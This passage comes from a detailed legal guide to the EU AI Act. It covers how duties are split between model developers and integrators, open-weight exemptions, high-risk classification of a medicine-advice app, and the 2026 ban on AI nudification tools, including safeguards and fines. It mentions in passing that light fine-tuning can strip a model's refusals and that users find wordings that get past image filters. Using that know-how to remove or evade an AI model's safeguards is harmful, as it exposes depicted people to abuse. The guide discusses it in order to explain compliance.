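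The model's developer has duties of its own if the model is general-purpose. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as speech transcription, so Whisper probably doesn't qualify. GPT-J probably doesn't either, because its training took only about 1.5 × 10²² operations.

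These guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission has said it will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

### When another company becomes the provider

Article 25(1) makes a reseller, customer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following.

| What the company does | Invented example |
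|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market | A staffing agency sells another firm's CV-ranking tool under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | A bank retrains a credit-scoring product and changes how it reaches decisions |
| Changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | An employer uses a general office chatbot to reject job applicants |

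Changes of purpose matter most to integrators with versatile products. The employer in the last row becomes the provider, but the integrator may also be a provider if it presented its chatbot as suitable for hiring. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, the integrator must exclude high-risk uses "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials, including its advertising, and a general ban in the terms of service is not enough. The May 2026 draft is not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect it to influence regulators.

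When a new provider takes over, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help the new one comply. The earlier wording required only "necessary information", access and assistance. The original provider must now also supply technical documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes", according to the comparison of the two texts in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*.

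This is the Act's most direct rule on passing on a known safety gap, but it binds the original provider of a system. A developer that releases only weights has probably not supplied a system, so the rule does little to help an integrator that downloads them. The rule is more likely to bind the integrator, which would have to tell the employer about the chatbot's known faults, including any it had read about in the model card. The integrator can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

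### The written agreement between supplier and integrator

An integrator with a high-risk product may need information that only the model's developer has. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide. The help must be enough for the integrator to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of tools, services and other components have the same duty.

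The article exempts suppliers that offer their components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The maker of an open-source search tool therefore doesn't need an agreement with the integrator, but OpenAI needs one for gpt-oss if the integrator's product is high-risk.

The amendment has made it less clear whether OpenAI is exempt for Whisper. It added "AI model" to the things a supplier might provide, but not to the things the exemption covers, so OpenAI is exempt only if a model still counts as a component. It probably does, because otherwise there would be no need to exclude general-purpose models from the exemption.

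Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that an integrator may demand information from a supplier only when the request serves a specific obligation under the Act, and that it may ask broader questions about components with more influence on the product's risks. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how far suppliers' duties extend.

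### When the model is a free download

An integrator that downloads gpt-oss accepts the Apache licence without negotiation, and OpenAI may never learn that the integrator exists. The licence does not oblige OpenAI to provide information or assistance, so it can hardly be the agreement that Article 25(4) requires. The EU also deliberately left open general-purpose models out of the exemption, which suggests that it did not consider a free licence sufficient.

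This is a problem for the integrator as well as the developer, because Article 25(4) requires both to make the agreement. The European Union has also added breaches of Article 25(4) to the list of infringements that can be fined. On a literal reading, a company that builds a high-risk product on downloaded weights without an agreement will break the law once the high-risk rules apply.

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the integrator for the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed they had accepted such uses. Schnurr argues that a supplier can't help a customer it doesn't know about, and that a broader duty might lead suppliers to withdraw from valuable fields such as medicine.

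These concerns are reasonable, but the proposal would leave the rule on open models with almost no effect. An Apache licence covers the weights, not any particular product, so most developers of open models would have no duties under the rule. Article 25(4) also lacks the opt-out that Article 25(2) gives providers of systems.

An integrator that rents the model from a cloud host has a contract with the host, but may still not get the developer's information. Schnurr suggests that each company obtain what it needs from its own supplier and pass it along. A host that only downloaded the same weights, though, has no agreement with the developer either. It can share its own tests and logs, but it may know no more than the integrator about how the developer trained the model.

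A developer could solve much of this by publishing the weights with a standard agreement that any provider of a high-risk system could accept. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can recommend voluntary contract terms that could serve as a starting point.

### The documentation that model developers owe

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations and to give it to companies that want to build on the model. This duty does not depend on an agreement or on whether the company's product is high-risk. According to the European Commission, the documentation includes the intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration instructions and information about the training data.

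This list does not include test results, which belong in a separate file that the developer prepares for the authorities. An integrator might therefore learn that a model sometimes invents facts, but not how often. An integrator that believes a developer has broken these rules can complain to the AI Office.

Article 53(2) removes the documentation duty for many open models. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence and public weights, architecture and usage information, and it must not pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission interprets the licence condition strictly.

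| Licence term | Can the model still qualify? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the authors | Yes |
| Users must share modified versions on similar terms | Yes |
| Proportionate limits on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or rights | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| No redistribution | No |
| A separate licence above a certain number of users | No |

The Apache and MIT licences meet this condition. Meta's Llama licence does not, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The "responsible AI" licences described earlier may qualify if their restrictions are proportionate and concern serious risks. The developer must not charge for the model or require users to buy support, but it can sell optional services. DeepSeek can therefore charge for access to R1 on its own servers and keep the exemption for the free weights.

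The condition on usage information narrows the exemption because, in the Commission's view, this information must cover at least the model's capabilities, its limitations and how to integrate it. A developer that publishes weights with an almost empty model card should not qualify. Chae and colleagues found many sparse cards, so some developers may be relying on an exemption they don't have.

The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Developers of the largest open models may therefore have to give integrators full documentation. Developers that qualify for the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

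### When fine-tuning makes the integrator a model provider

An integrator that changes a general-purpose model enough becomes the provider of the modified model as well as of its own product. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. An integrator that fine-tunes the whole model on 50 million tokens of medical text uses 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. It would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

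If the integrator can't determine or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The fine-tuning in this example would still be more than ten thousand times too small to reach the threshold. Even a company that crosses the threshold for an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

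This test exempts nearly all integrators from the duties of a model provider, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and says that it may change its approach. An integrator whose fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards still has to meet whatever duties the Act places on its product.

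### Models whose developers exclude the EU

If a developer releases a model outside the EU and an integrator then sells a product containing it in the EU, the Commission treats the model as having entered the EU market too. The developer is normally the model's provider and has to meet the model rules, even if it has no wish to follow EU law.

If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of its model in the EU, including use inside other companies' products, an integrator that uses the model there becomes the provider of both the model and the system. It may have to prepare documentation and a summary of training data for a model it did not train, using information it has never seen. It may also be breaching the licence. Integrators should check for territorial restrictions before choosing a model, because becoming its provider this way could bring far more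 work than fine-tuning.

### What a high-risk provider must do about a known gap

If the Act classifies the medicine-advice app as high-risk, each of these articles requires the company to address the model's tendency to invent facts.

| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Treat invented facts as a known risk, reduce it through design as far as technically feasible, and test the app against limits set in advance |
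| 10, data | Check that the training and test data suit the purpose, and look for gaps and bias |
| 11, technical documentation | Describe the design and the test results before sale, and keep the description current |
| 12, records | Make the app log events automatically, so that staff can trace risky answers |
| 13, instructions | Explain the app's accuracy and the circumstances in which it may fail |
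| 14, human oversight | Design the app so that people can recognise errors, override it and stop it |
| 15, accuracy and security | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and resist errors and attacks throughout the app's life |
| 17, quality management | Assign responsibilities and write procedures for testing, changes and incidents |
| 72, monitoring after sale | Collect evidence from real use and correct problems that appear |

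The company must also complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the product meets these requirements, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 9 requires the company to deal with known risks, so it can't excuse a wrong answer by pointing to the developer's warning. The warning still helps the company decide what to test first.

The Act sets no maximum error rate, and what counts as "appropriate" accuracy depends on the product's purpose. Technical standards are meant to make such requirements more precise, but the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. By then, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

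Schnurr lists what suppliers could share to help with these duties, including the risks they have found, how they tested, what makes performance worse and how they checked the training data. The integrator can replace some of this information by testing its finished product. It can't check training data it has never received, so Article 10 may be the hardest requirement to meet with an open model whose developer publishes only a summary of that data.

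Running an open model makes record-keeping easier because the company can keep its own logs, while a customer of a hosted service may not have access to the host's logs. Learning about new risks is harder, because Schnurr wants suppliers to warn customers about them, but the developer of a free model usually has no list of customers. The integrator should watch for the developer's announcements and for reports of incidents in other products built on the same model.

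### What deployers owe

A hospital or employer that uses a high-risk system has a shorter list of duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and make sure any data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must also inform workers before using such a system on them.

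To meet these duties, deployers depend heavily on the integrator. A hospital can hardly watch for a known type of error if the instructions don't mention it. The medicine-advice app has no deployer, so its company would have to build a substitute for this oversight into the product, such as a referral to a pharmacist when the app has no reliable answer.

### How little applies outside the high-risk list

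A product can be high-risk because certain EU product-safety laws cover it or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The annex includes recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system, and it can't use this exception for a system that profiles people.

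Companion chatbots like Chai's are not on the high-risk list, and a transcription tool that only drafts notes would normally fall outside the high-risk rules too. For such products, the main duty is disclosure under Article 50. The provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. With some exceptions, it must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that they are AI-generated. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain other uses.

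The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain these rules. According to Paul Weiss, a notice hidden in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders.

Providers and deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, and no company may engage in the practices that Article 5 prohibits, which now include generating intimate images of people without their consent. Schnurr notes that providers must inform the authorities if they have reason to believe any AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But none of these rules requires an ordinary chatbot to have the risk management, accuracy testing or monitoring that a high-risk product needs.

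### The timetable and fines

The amendment gives companies considerably more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, which had been due to start applying in August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers that release new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 disclosure; Commission fines for model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
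| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Under these dates, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet the model rules for the original R1, which it released in January 2025. But OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cut-off, so those rules have applied to it from the start.

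Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design. Replacing a base model with a safer one might count as a significant change, so the exemption could discourage a company from closing a known safety gap.

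A company that breaches the high-risk duties, Article 50 or the supplier rules in Article 25 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. An integrator with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000 for such a breach. The Commission can also fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

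National authorities will supervise most integrators that build on another company's model. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems whose provider also developed the model. If the medicine-advice app were investigated, a national authority could therefore examine the product while the AI Office examined the model's developer.

### Classifying the medicine-advice app

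Annex III does not list the medicine-advice app's use. It does cover systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but the app only answers questions about medicines. The app is more likely to fall under the high-risk rules through the Medical Device Regulation.

An AI product is high-risk by this route if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment before sale. The company advertises advice about medicines, and its app tells individual users whether they can take two drugs together. In a 2017 case about prescribing software, *Snitem and Philips France*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a function using a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device. Software that informs treatment decisions normally needs an independent assessment, so the app is probably high-risk.

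A disclaimer that the answers are "for information only" would not change this if the rest of the product encouraged people to rely on them. Regulators judge the intended purpose partly from advertising and instructions. The model developer's advice against medical use doesn't relieve the company of responsibility either, because the company chose that purpose for its app.

The safer design described earlier, where the warnings come from a database instead of the model, is harder to classify. The database function might still be a medical device. Under the amended Act, AI that only assists users in ways unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health is. If the model could confuse two similar drug names, the AI part of the app could still be high-risk.

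The AI Act's high-risk rules would apply to the app from August 2028, unless it was on sale before then and its design has not changed significantly since. The Medical Device Regulation applies now, so the company can't wait until 2028 to deal with dangerous answers. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws give equivalent protection, which may remove some duplicate duties.

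### Should the duties fall on developers or integrators?

The Act gives its heaviest duties to the company that chooses a high-risk use and mainly requires documentation from the model's developer. This largely matches Buytaert's principle that responsibility should follow control. The company behind the medicine-advice app decides who uses it, which questions it accepts and where its answers come from. Requiring every model developer to prepare for all possible medical uses would create work for many developers whose models are never used with patients.

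*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a reason to doubt rules that apply only to applications. In its mathematical model, a developer builds a general technology and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The two bargain in advance over how to share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

They find that a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard would. The developer can do less safety work because the law now obliges the specialist to make up the difference, and the specialist may stop at the legal minimum. Well-chosen standards for both companies can improve safety and benefit both, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

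This theoretical result does not show that the AI Act makes products less safe. The Act also regulates model developers, and its requirements for high-risk products are demanding. The concern applies more to products outside the high-risk list, where integrators face few safety requirements and developers of many open models are exempt from the documentation duty. The theory also assumes that the developer shares in the specialist's revenue. A developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the medicine app, and so have even less financial reason to make the app safe.

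Williams, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify models can add dangerous abilities or weaken safety features, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective. But these companies are so numerous and varied that regulating all of them directly could be impractical and discourage innovation. Williams and colleagues expect the law will need to make original developers reduce the risks from later modifications. They would consider direct duties for downstream companies that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

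Open weights make that approach harder to apply because the developer cannot control downloaded copies. Before release, however, the developer can test how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards and publish the results.

The case for a duty on developers to publish test results is strongest when they already know about a weakness, because publishing costs little compared with training the model. Those results would help the medicine company more than a right to negotiate with a developer that has never heard of it. The company would still have to test its own app, because the developer's results can't show whether the app's database is correct or its warnings are clear.

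## Image generators: the EU ban that requires safeguards against foreseeable misuse

Outside the high-risk list, the AI Act rarely requires an integrator to prevent harm. Image generators have been an exception since 2 December 2026. A company may not offer one in the EU if users can easily make sexual pictures of real people with it and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop them. The medicine-advice app produces only text, so this rule does not apply to it.

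### Websites built on open image models

Open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, let small companies offer image generation without training their own model. Some operators used these models to build websites that turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited sites. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), people had taken free, open-source models and trained them further on pornography and child sexual abuse images.

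The 16 sites charged users for the pictures and had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Some produced images only of adults, others also allowed images of children, and one used the lack of consent as a selling point. The city alleges that the operators broke state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, as well as California's unfair competition law. It wants the sites removed, their owners permanently barred from this business, and civil penalties.

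Victims can rarely bring such a case themselves. Yvonne Meré, Chiu's chief deputy, said in the Los Angeles Times article *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) that the finished pictures carry no mark linking them to a website. The city could investigate the sites without first tracing a particular image.

The first judgment came in June 2025. The operator Briver LLC agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Chiu told Mantzarlis, in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026), that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. He said it expected to win against at least three more by default, which happens when a defendant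 does not respond, and that eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

That is a real result for one city's lawyers, but it took 18 months, and a site that closes in California may still operate elsewhere. The suit also follows the division of control described earlier, since it targets the operators who chose the purpose and sold the service rather than the developers of the underlying models.

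A general-purpose product can cause the same harm on a larger scale. Grok, the chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced an estimated three million sexualised images in the 11 days after a new image-editing feature launched on X. About 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes these figures from an outside report. The state has an interest in them because it is defending its nudification ban against xAI. Still, they help explain why a ban limited to purpose-built websites would miss much of the problem.

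### Abuse images in the training data

Some of the risk may come from the models' training data. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse images through LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion image links and captions. Outside experts confirmed more than a thousand of them. Developers had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset. LAION, the German non-profit that created the dataset, took it offline and released a cleaned version in 2024.

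The finding shows that developers had trained on data that nobody had checked properly, though not how much the images, a thousand out of five billion, influenced any model. An integrator that downloads the finished weights cannot remove those images from the training data, but it can ask which dataset the developer used, choose a model whose developer filtered the data, and test what the model produces.

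### What the ban covers

The European Parliament approved the ban in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, as part of a wider package of amendments (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban added two points to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, videos, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

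Consent under point (ba) must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation or alteration itself. Someone who agreed to pose for a photo has not agreed to a nude version of it, and the user who uploads the photo cannot consent for the person in it. The EU's explanatory recitals are detailed enough to classify most ordinary cases.

| Output | Does point (ba) cover it? |
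|---|---|
| Realistic nude of a real person, made from a clothed photo without consent | Yes |
| Sexual audio in a credible copy of a real person's voice, without consent | Yes |
| An existing nude photo altered to expose more, without consent | Yes |
| The same photo with a new background or better contrast | No |
| Clothes try-on picture that shows no intimate parts | No |
| Realistic nude of a person who does not exist | No |
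| Cartoonish or physically impossible body | No |

Realism depends on the person's face, voice or body, not on the setting, so a believable nude of a politician on the moon would still count as realistic.

Point (bb) has no exception for consent, and the recitals include wholly synthetic material in its scope. It does allow a "without right" defence where national law permits certain acts, such as police work. The recitals also mention legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban. Because the defence depends on national law, an integrator should take legal advice before testing its system's compliance. It can safely start by disconnecting the image model, so that nothing is generated, and checking whether its filter blocks a request.

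### The test for providers

A provider breaks the ban by placing a system on the market, or putting it into service, in either of two situations. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The sites in the San Francisco suit would have had little basis for disputing that this was their purpose, given their own advertising.

The second situation matters for companies that never wanted this use. Here, the sale is illegal only if three conditions are all met. First, the system's design, training, capabilities or features must make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Second, a user must be able to obtain it without significant technical modification. Third, the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported.

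Given the publicity around Grok and the San Francisco sites, it will rarely be in doubt that misuse of a tool that edits photos of people was foreseeable. The regulation does not define "reproducible", but the word probably excludes a one-off result and includes a request that works repeatedly, even if some attempts fail. "Significant technical modification" is also undefined, although most disputes about open models are likely to depend on its meaning.

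The ban makes safeguards against a known kind of misuse a condition of selling the product. Unlike the high-risk duties, it applies whatever the product is for and requires no conformity assessment or quality management system.

### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use. The list is not compulsory or complete, and the provider cannot apply several of the measures when someone else runs the weights on their own computer.

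| Measure | What it could mean for an image generator | Does it remain after someone downloads the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Remove sexual and abusive images before training | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
| Refusal training | Train the model not to produce the material | Yes, but further training can undo it |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Fixed instructions and limits on what the app may return | No |
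| Runtime prompt guardrails | Check each request before it reaches the model | No |
| Content classification and filtering | Check the uploaded photo and the finished picture | Only if the new holder installs and keeps the filter |
| Usage restrictions | Refuse certain edits to photos of real people | Only as licence terms |
| Abuse detection | Find accounts that keep trying | No |
| Notice and action | Let victims report an image, and act on the report | Only for the developer's own release |

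An integrator that runs its own app can use every measure from the third row down. It can also choose a base model whose developer has already taken the first two. As with text, the integrator has to check the finished image before the user sees it, since the user may save a copy.

Filters cannot detect whether the person in a photo has consented, so most general image apps will find it simplest to block all realistic nudity involving real people. Under recital 12, a company that wants to offer lawful sexual images should have a reliable way to obtain the depicted person's consent and prove it later, in line with data protection law. A checkbox in which the user promises that everyone agreed would hardly be reliable.

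### When safeguards are adequate

According to recital 12, measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material. The provider must account for known misuse and tricks that users could foreseeably try without significant technical modification.

"Demonstrably" means that the company needs test results for its own product, not just an installed filter. The tests need to cover disguised requests as well as plain ones, and the company should keep the results. "State of the art" means that a filter that was adequate at launch may become inadequate as better ones appear.

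Article 5 requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, but under the more lenient recital, it is enough to reduce its likelihood sufficiently. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. A sensible reading is that filters don't have to be perfect, but a company that cites the recital to defend a high failure rate is taking a risk.

The number of images that get past a filter also depends on the scale of the service. If a filter had stopped 99% of three million attempts in 11 days, the estimated number of Grok images, about 30,000 images would still have got through. With the same filter, a small app with 100 such attempts a day would let through about one a day. Neither the article nor the recital gives an acceptable percentage, so regulators may look at the number of victims as well as the rate.

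The duty to correct misuse continues after launch. When a provider observes a way around its safeguards, or someone reports one, it must take adequate measures, as far as is reasonable for that system. For providers that keep effective control through a platform or web interface, the recital suggests following up and reporting misuse, within the limits of privacy law. For example, an app company could close the gap in its filter, suspend the user's account and check whether other users had found the same workaround.

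### What the ban means for open releases

According to Recital 12, regulators should consider a system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)" when deciding which corrections are reasonable. A developer of open weights can publish a better version, warn the download platforms and stop distributing the old files. It cannot repair the copies that people already hold, and the recital appears to allow for this.

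The AI Act excludes many free and open-source systems from its scope, but not those that fall under Article 5. The allowance for release strategy concerns corrections after misuse and does not provide for an open release to start with weaker safeguards.

The ban applies to AI systems, but weights alone are normally a model, so a developer that publishes only weights could argue that it has not placed a system on the market. That argument is weaker if the release includes a program that lets people generate pictures from typed requests. The recital's mention of open-source releases suggests that the EU expected the ban to reach at least some of them.

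Recital 12 adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. A developer can therefore keep improving how its model depicts people, as long as any system it releases has suitable protection.

### The narrower rule for deployers

An organisation that only uses an image generator breaks the ban if it uses the system "for the purpose of" making the prohibited material, however good or bad the safeguards are. It is liable whether it circumvents a good filter for this purpose or uses an app with no filter.

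An advertising agency that makes product pictures with an unfiltered generator does not break the ban, even though the provider may have broken it by selling the generator. The ban also does not cover accidental output. It treats providers and deployers differently because a provider can protect every user at once, while a deployer usually controls only its own requests.

Private users are not deployers, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home probably falls outside the ban, although Stanciuc writes that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. Against the teenager, the victim would need to rely on criminal law and national rights to privacy, dignity and one's own image, which the recitals leave in place. The victim could also use the ban against the app company.

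### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. The maximum for the integrator with a turnover of €2 million is therefore €140,000, compared with €60,000 for breaching a high-risk duty.

According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the lower maximum fine for violating the nudification ban does not apply to small mid-caps, the EU's term for companies one size above medium. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €40 million could therefore be fined at most €2.8 million, while a small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million could be fined up to €35 million.

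National authorities and the AI Office divide supervision as described earlier, and the office also covers generators built into very large online platforms. The office can order changes, make a company's promises legally binding, withdraw a product from the market and charge the company for the investigation. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, published on 2 December 2026, adds that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court.

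On the same day, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It asked how nudification apps reach people through these services, whether the companies had assessed the risks, and what they do to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. This could matter more than fines against operators who hide their names, because an app that disappears from both stores loses most of the customers it could easily reach, wherever its owner lives.

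### Three invented cases

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a general image model with a small program for running it. The developer removed sexual images from the training data, and its tests found that ordinary requests do not produce realistic nudes of real people. This release is probably lawful. If another company later trains the model on pornography and opens a website that digitally undresses people, that company is the website's provider and breaks the ban because of the website's purpose.

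However, a developer that left pornography in the training data and relied on a filter that anyone can switch off in the settings would probably be in breach, provided that its release counts as a system. Changing a setting is hardly a significant technical modification, and the outcome is foreseeable and repeatable.

The outcome is less clear when a stranger publishes an altered copy that needs no technical skill to use. The fairest approach is to judge each release separately, because the developer's own version must still be modified before it can be misused, while the person sharing the altered copy has already made that change. But the developer would have to respond once it learned of the copy, for instance by reporting it to the download platform.

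**An integrator offers an image app without filters.** A company builds the badly protected model into an app for editing holiday photos. Its advertising is harmless and its terms forbid sexual images of real people, but it adds no checks on requests or pictures.

The second test applies most clearly to this company. Users can make the prohibited material with an ordinary request, and no technical measure stops them. A sentence in the terms is a usage restriction of a kind, but it doesn't prevent misuse by itself. The company also cannot blame the model's developer, because the duty applies to the system the company sells. It may be in breach before anyone has made an illegal image, since the ban concerns what the product readily allows.

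**An integrator's filters sometimes fail.** Another company uses the same model but checks each request, each uploaded photo and each finished picture. Before launch, it tested the app with thousands of attempts to misuse it, including disguised ones, and fixed the failures it found. Three months later, users discover a new wording that gets past the checks about one time in 50.

Under Recital 12, not every such failure is a breach. The company can show its tests, compare its filters with those of similar products and argue that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood of misuse. It has a good defence if it then closes the gap within days, suspends the accounts involved and adds the new wording to its tests. But if it leaves victims' reports unread for weeks, its filters no longer protect it, because the legal test includes correcting reported misuse.

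### The draft guidelines

The Commission published draft guidelines on how both bans apply on 2 December and will accept comments until 8 January 2027. They will accompany its existing guidelines on other prohibited practices. Like the Commission's other guidelines on the AI Act, they will not be binding.

Integrators had to comply on the day the draft appeared, so they will have no final guidance for at least the first five weeks. Companies with test results could probably offer the most useful comments, because they could show how well current filters work and how often they block harmless pictures. Developers of open models would benefit most from a definition of "significant technical modification".

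### Is the rule too vague?

A company facing a fine of €35 million has good reason to ask what "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" mean. Two careful companies could read Article 5 and choose different filters, and the regulator might accept only one of them. Small companies, which cannot easily pay for legal advice and repeated testing, may block far more than the law requires, including medical drawings, art and swimwear.

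A precise rule would also have problems. Users would soon have learned to defeat any particular filter the EU required, and a required success rate of 99% would have given companies no reason to do better. Safety law often relies on general standards for this reason. The recitals also protect some of the uses at risk by excluding non-realistic art, try-on apps that keep intimate parts covered, and medical uses with consent from the ban.

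The ban's vagueness is tolerable in clear cases, such as an app with no filters. It is a bigger problem for an honest company whose filter works well but not perfectly. The EU could have reduced this problem by publishing final guidelines before the ban applied.

### Does the rule burden open development?

The other concern is that "state of the art" may come to mean whatever large hosted services can do. OpenAI or Google can check every request and close an account, but a university group that publishes weights cannot. If regulators expected the same success rate from both, some groups might stop releasing image models, even for uses unrelated to nudity.

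The recital's reference to release strategy and the requirement that measures be reasonable for the particular system both address part of this concern. Developers can also clean their data before release. This requires no control over users afterwards, but it costs money and may make the model worse at drawing human bodies.

Other critics think the EU has asked too little. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in, or associated with, deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. The count includes members whose names appeared on pages that may never have contained an image. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 were named on "gateway" pages that link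 a person's profile to a nudification tool.

Shultz and colleagues want full enforcement of the ban, and rules that cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They would also place duties on app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. The ban works well against a company that has an office, customers and a reputation in the EU. The proposals address its weakness against anonymous operators abroad, who can use weights they downloaded years ago and ignore the ban until somebody cuts off their payments or web address. San Francisco had the same difficulty and was still trying to serve one of its defendants in February 2026.

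Stricter duties on the developers of open models would do little about such operators, because the old weights remain available and the duties would help only with future models. Pressure on the companies that carry traffic and handle payments can reach services built on old or future models.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

Minnesota enacted its own ban on 7 May 2026, with 197 lawmakers in favour and one against. Fortune (2026) called it the first such state law. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which draws on reports by Reuters and CBS, describes the law's main rules.

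| | European Union | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers, and deployers that seek to make the material | Website operators, software developers and others who let users make the images |
| What the ban covers | Realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Realistic images of an identifiable person showing an intimate part that the original photo did not |
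| Safeguards | A general-purpose tool is lawful if its safeguards are reasonable and adequate | No such allowance in the reported rule |
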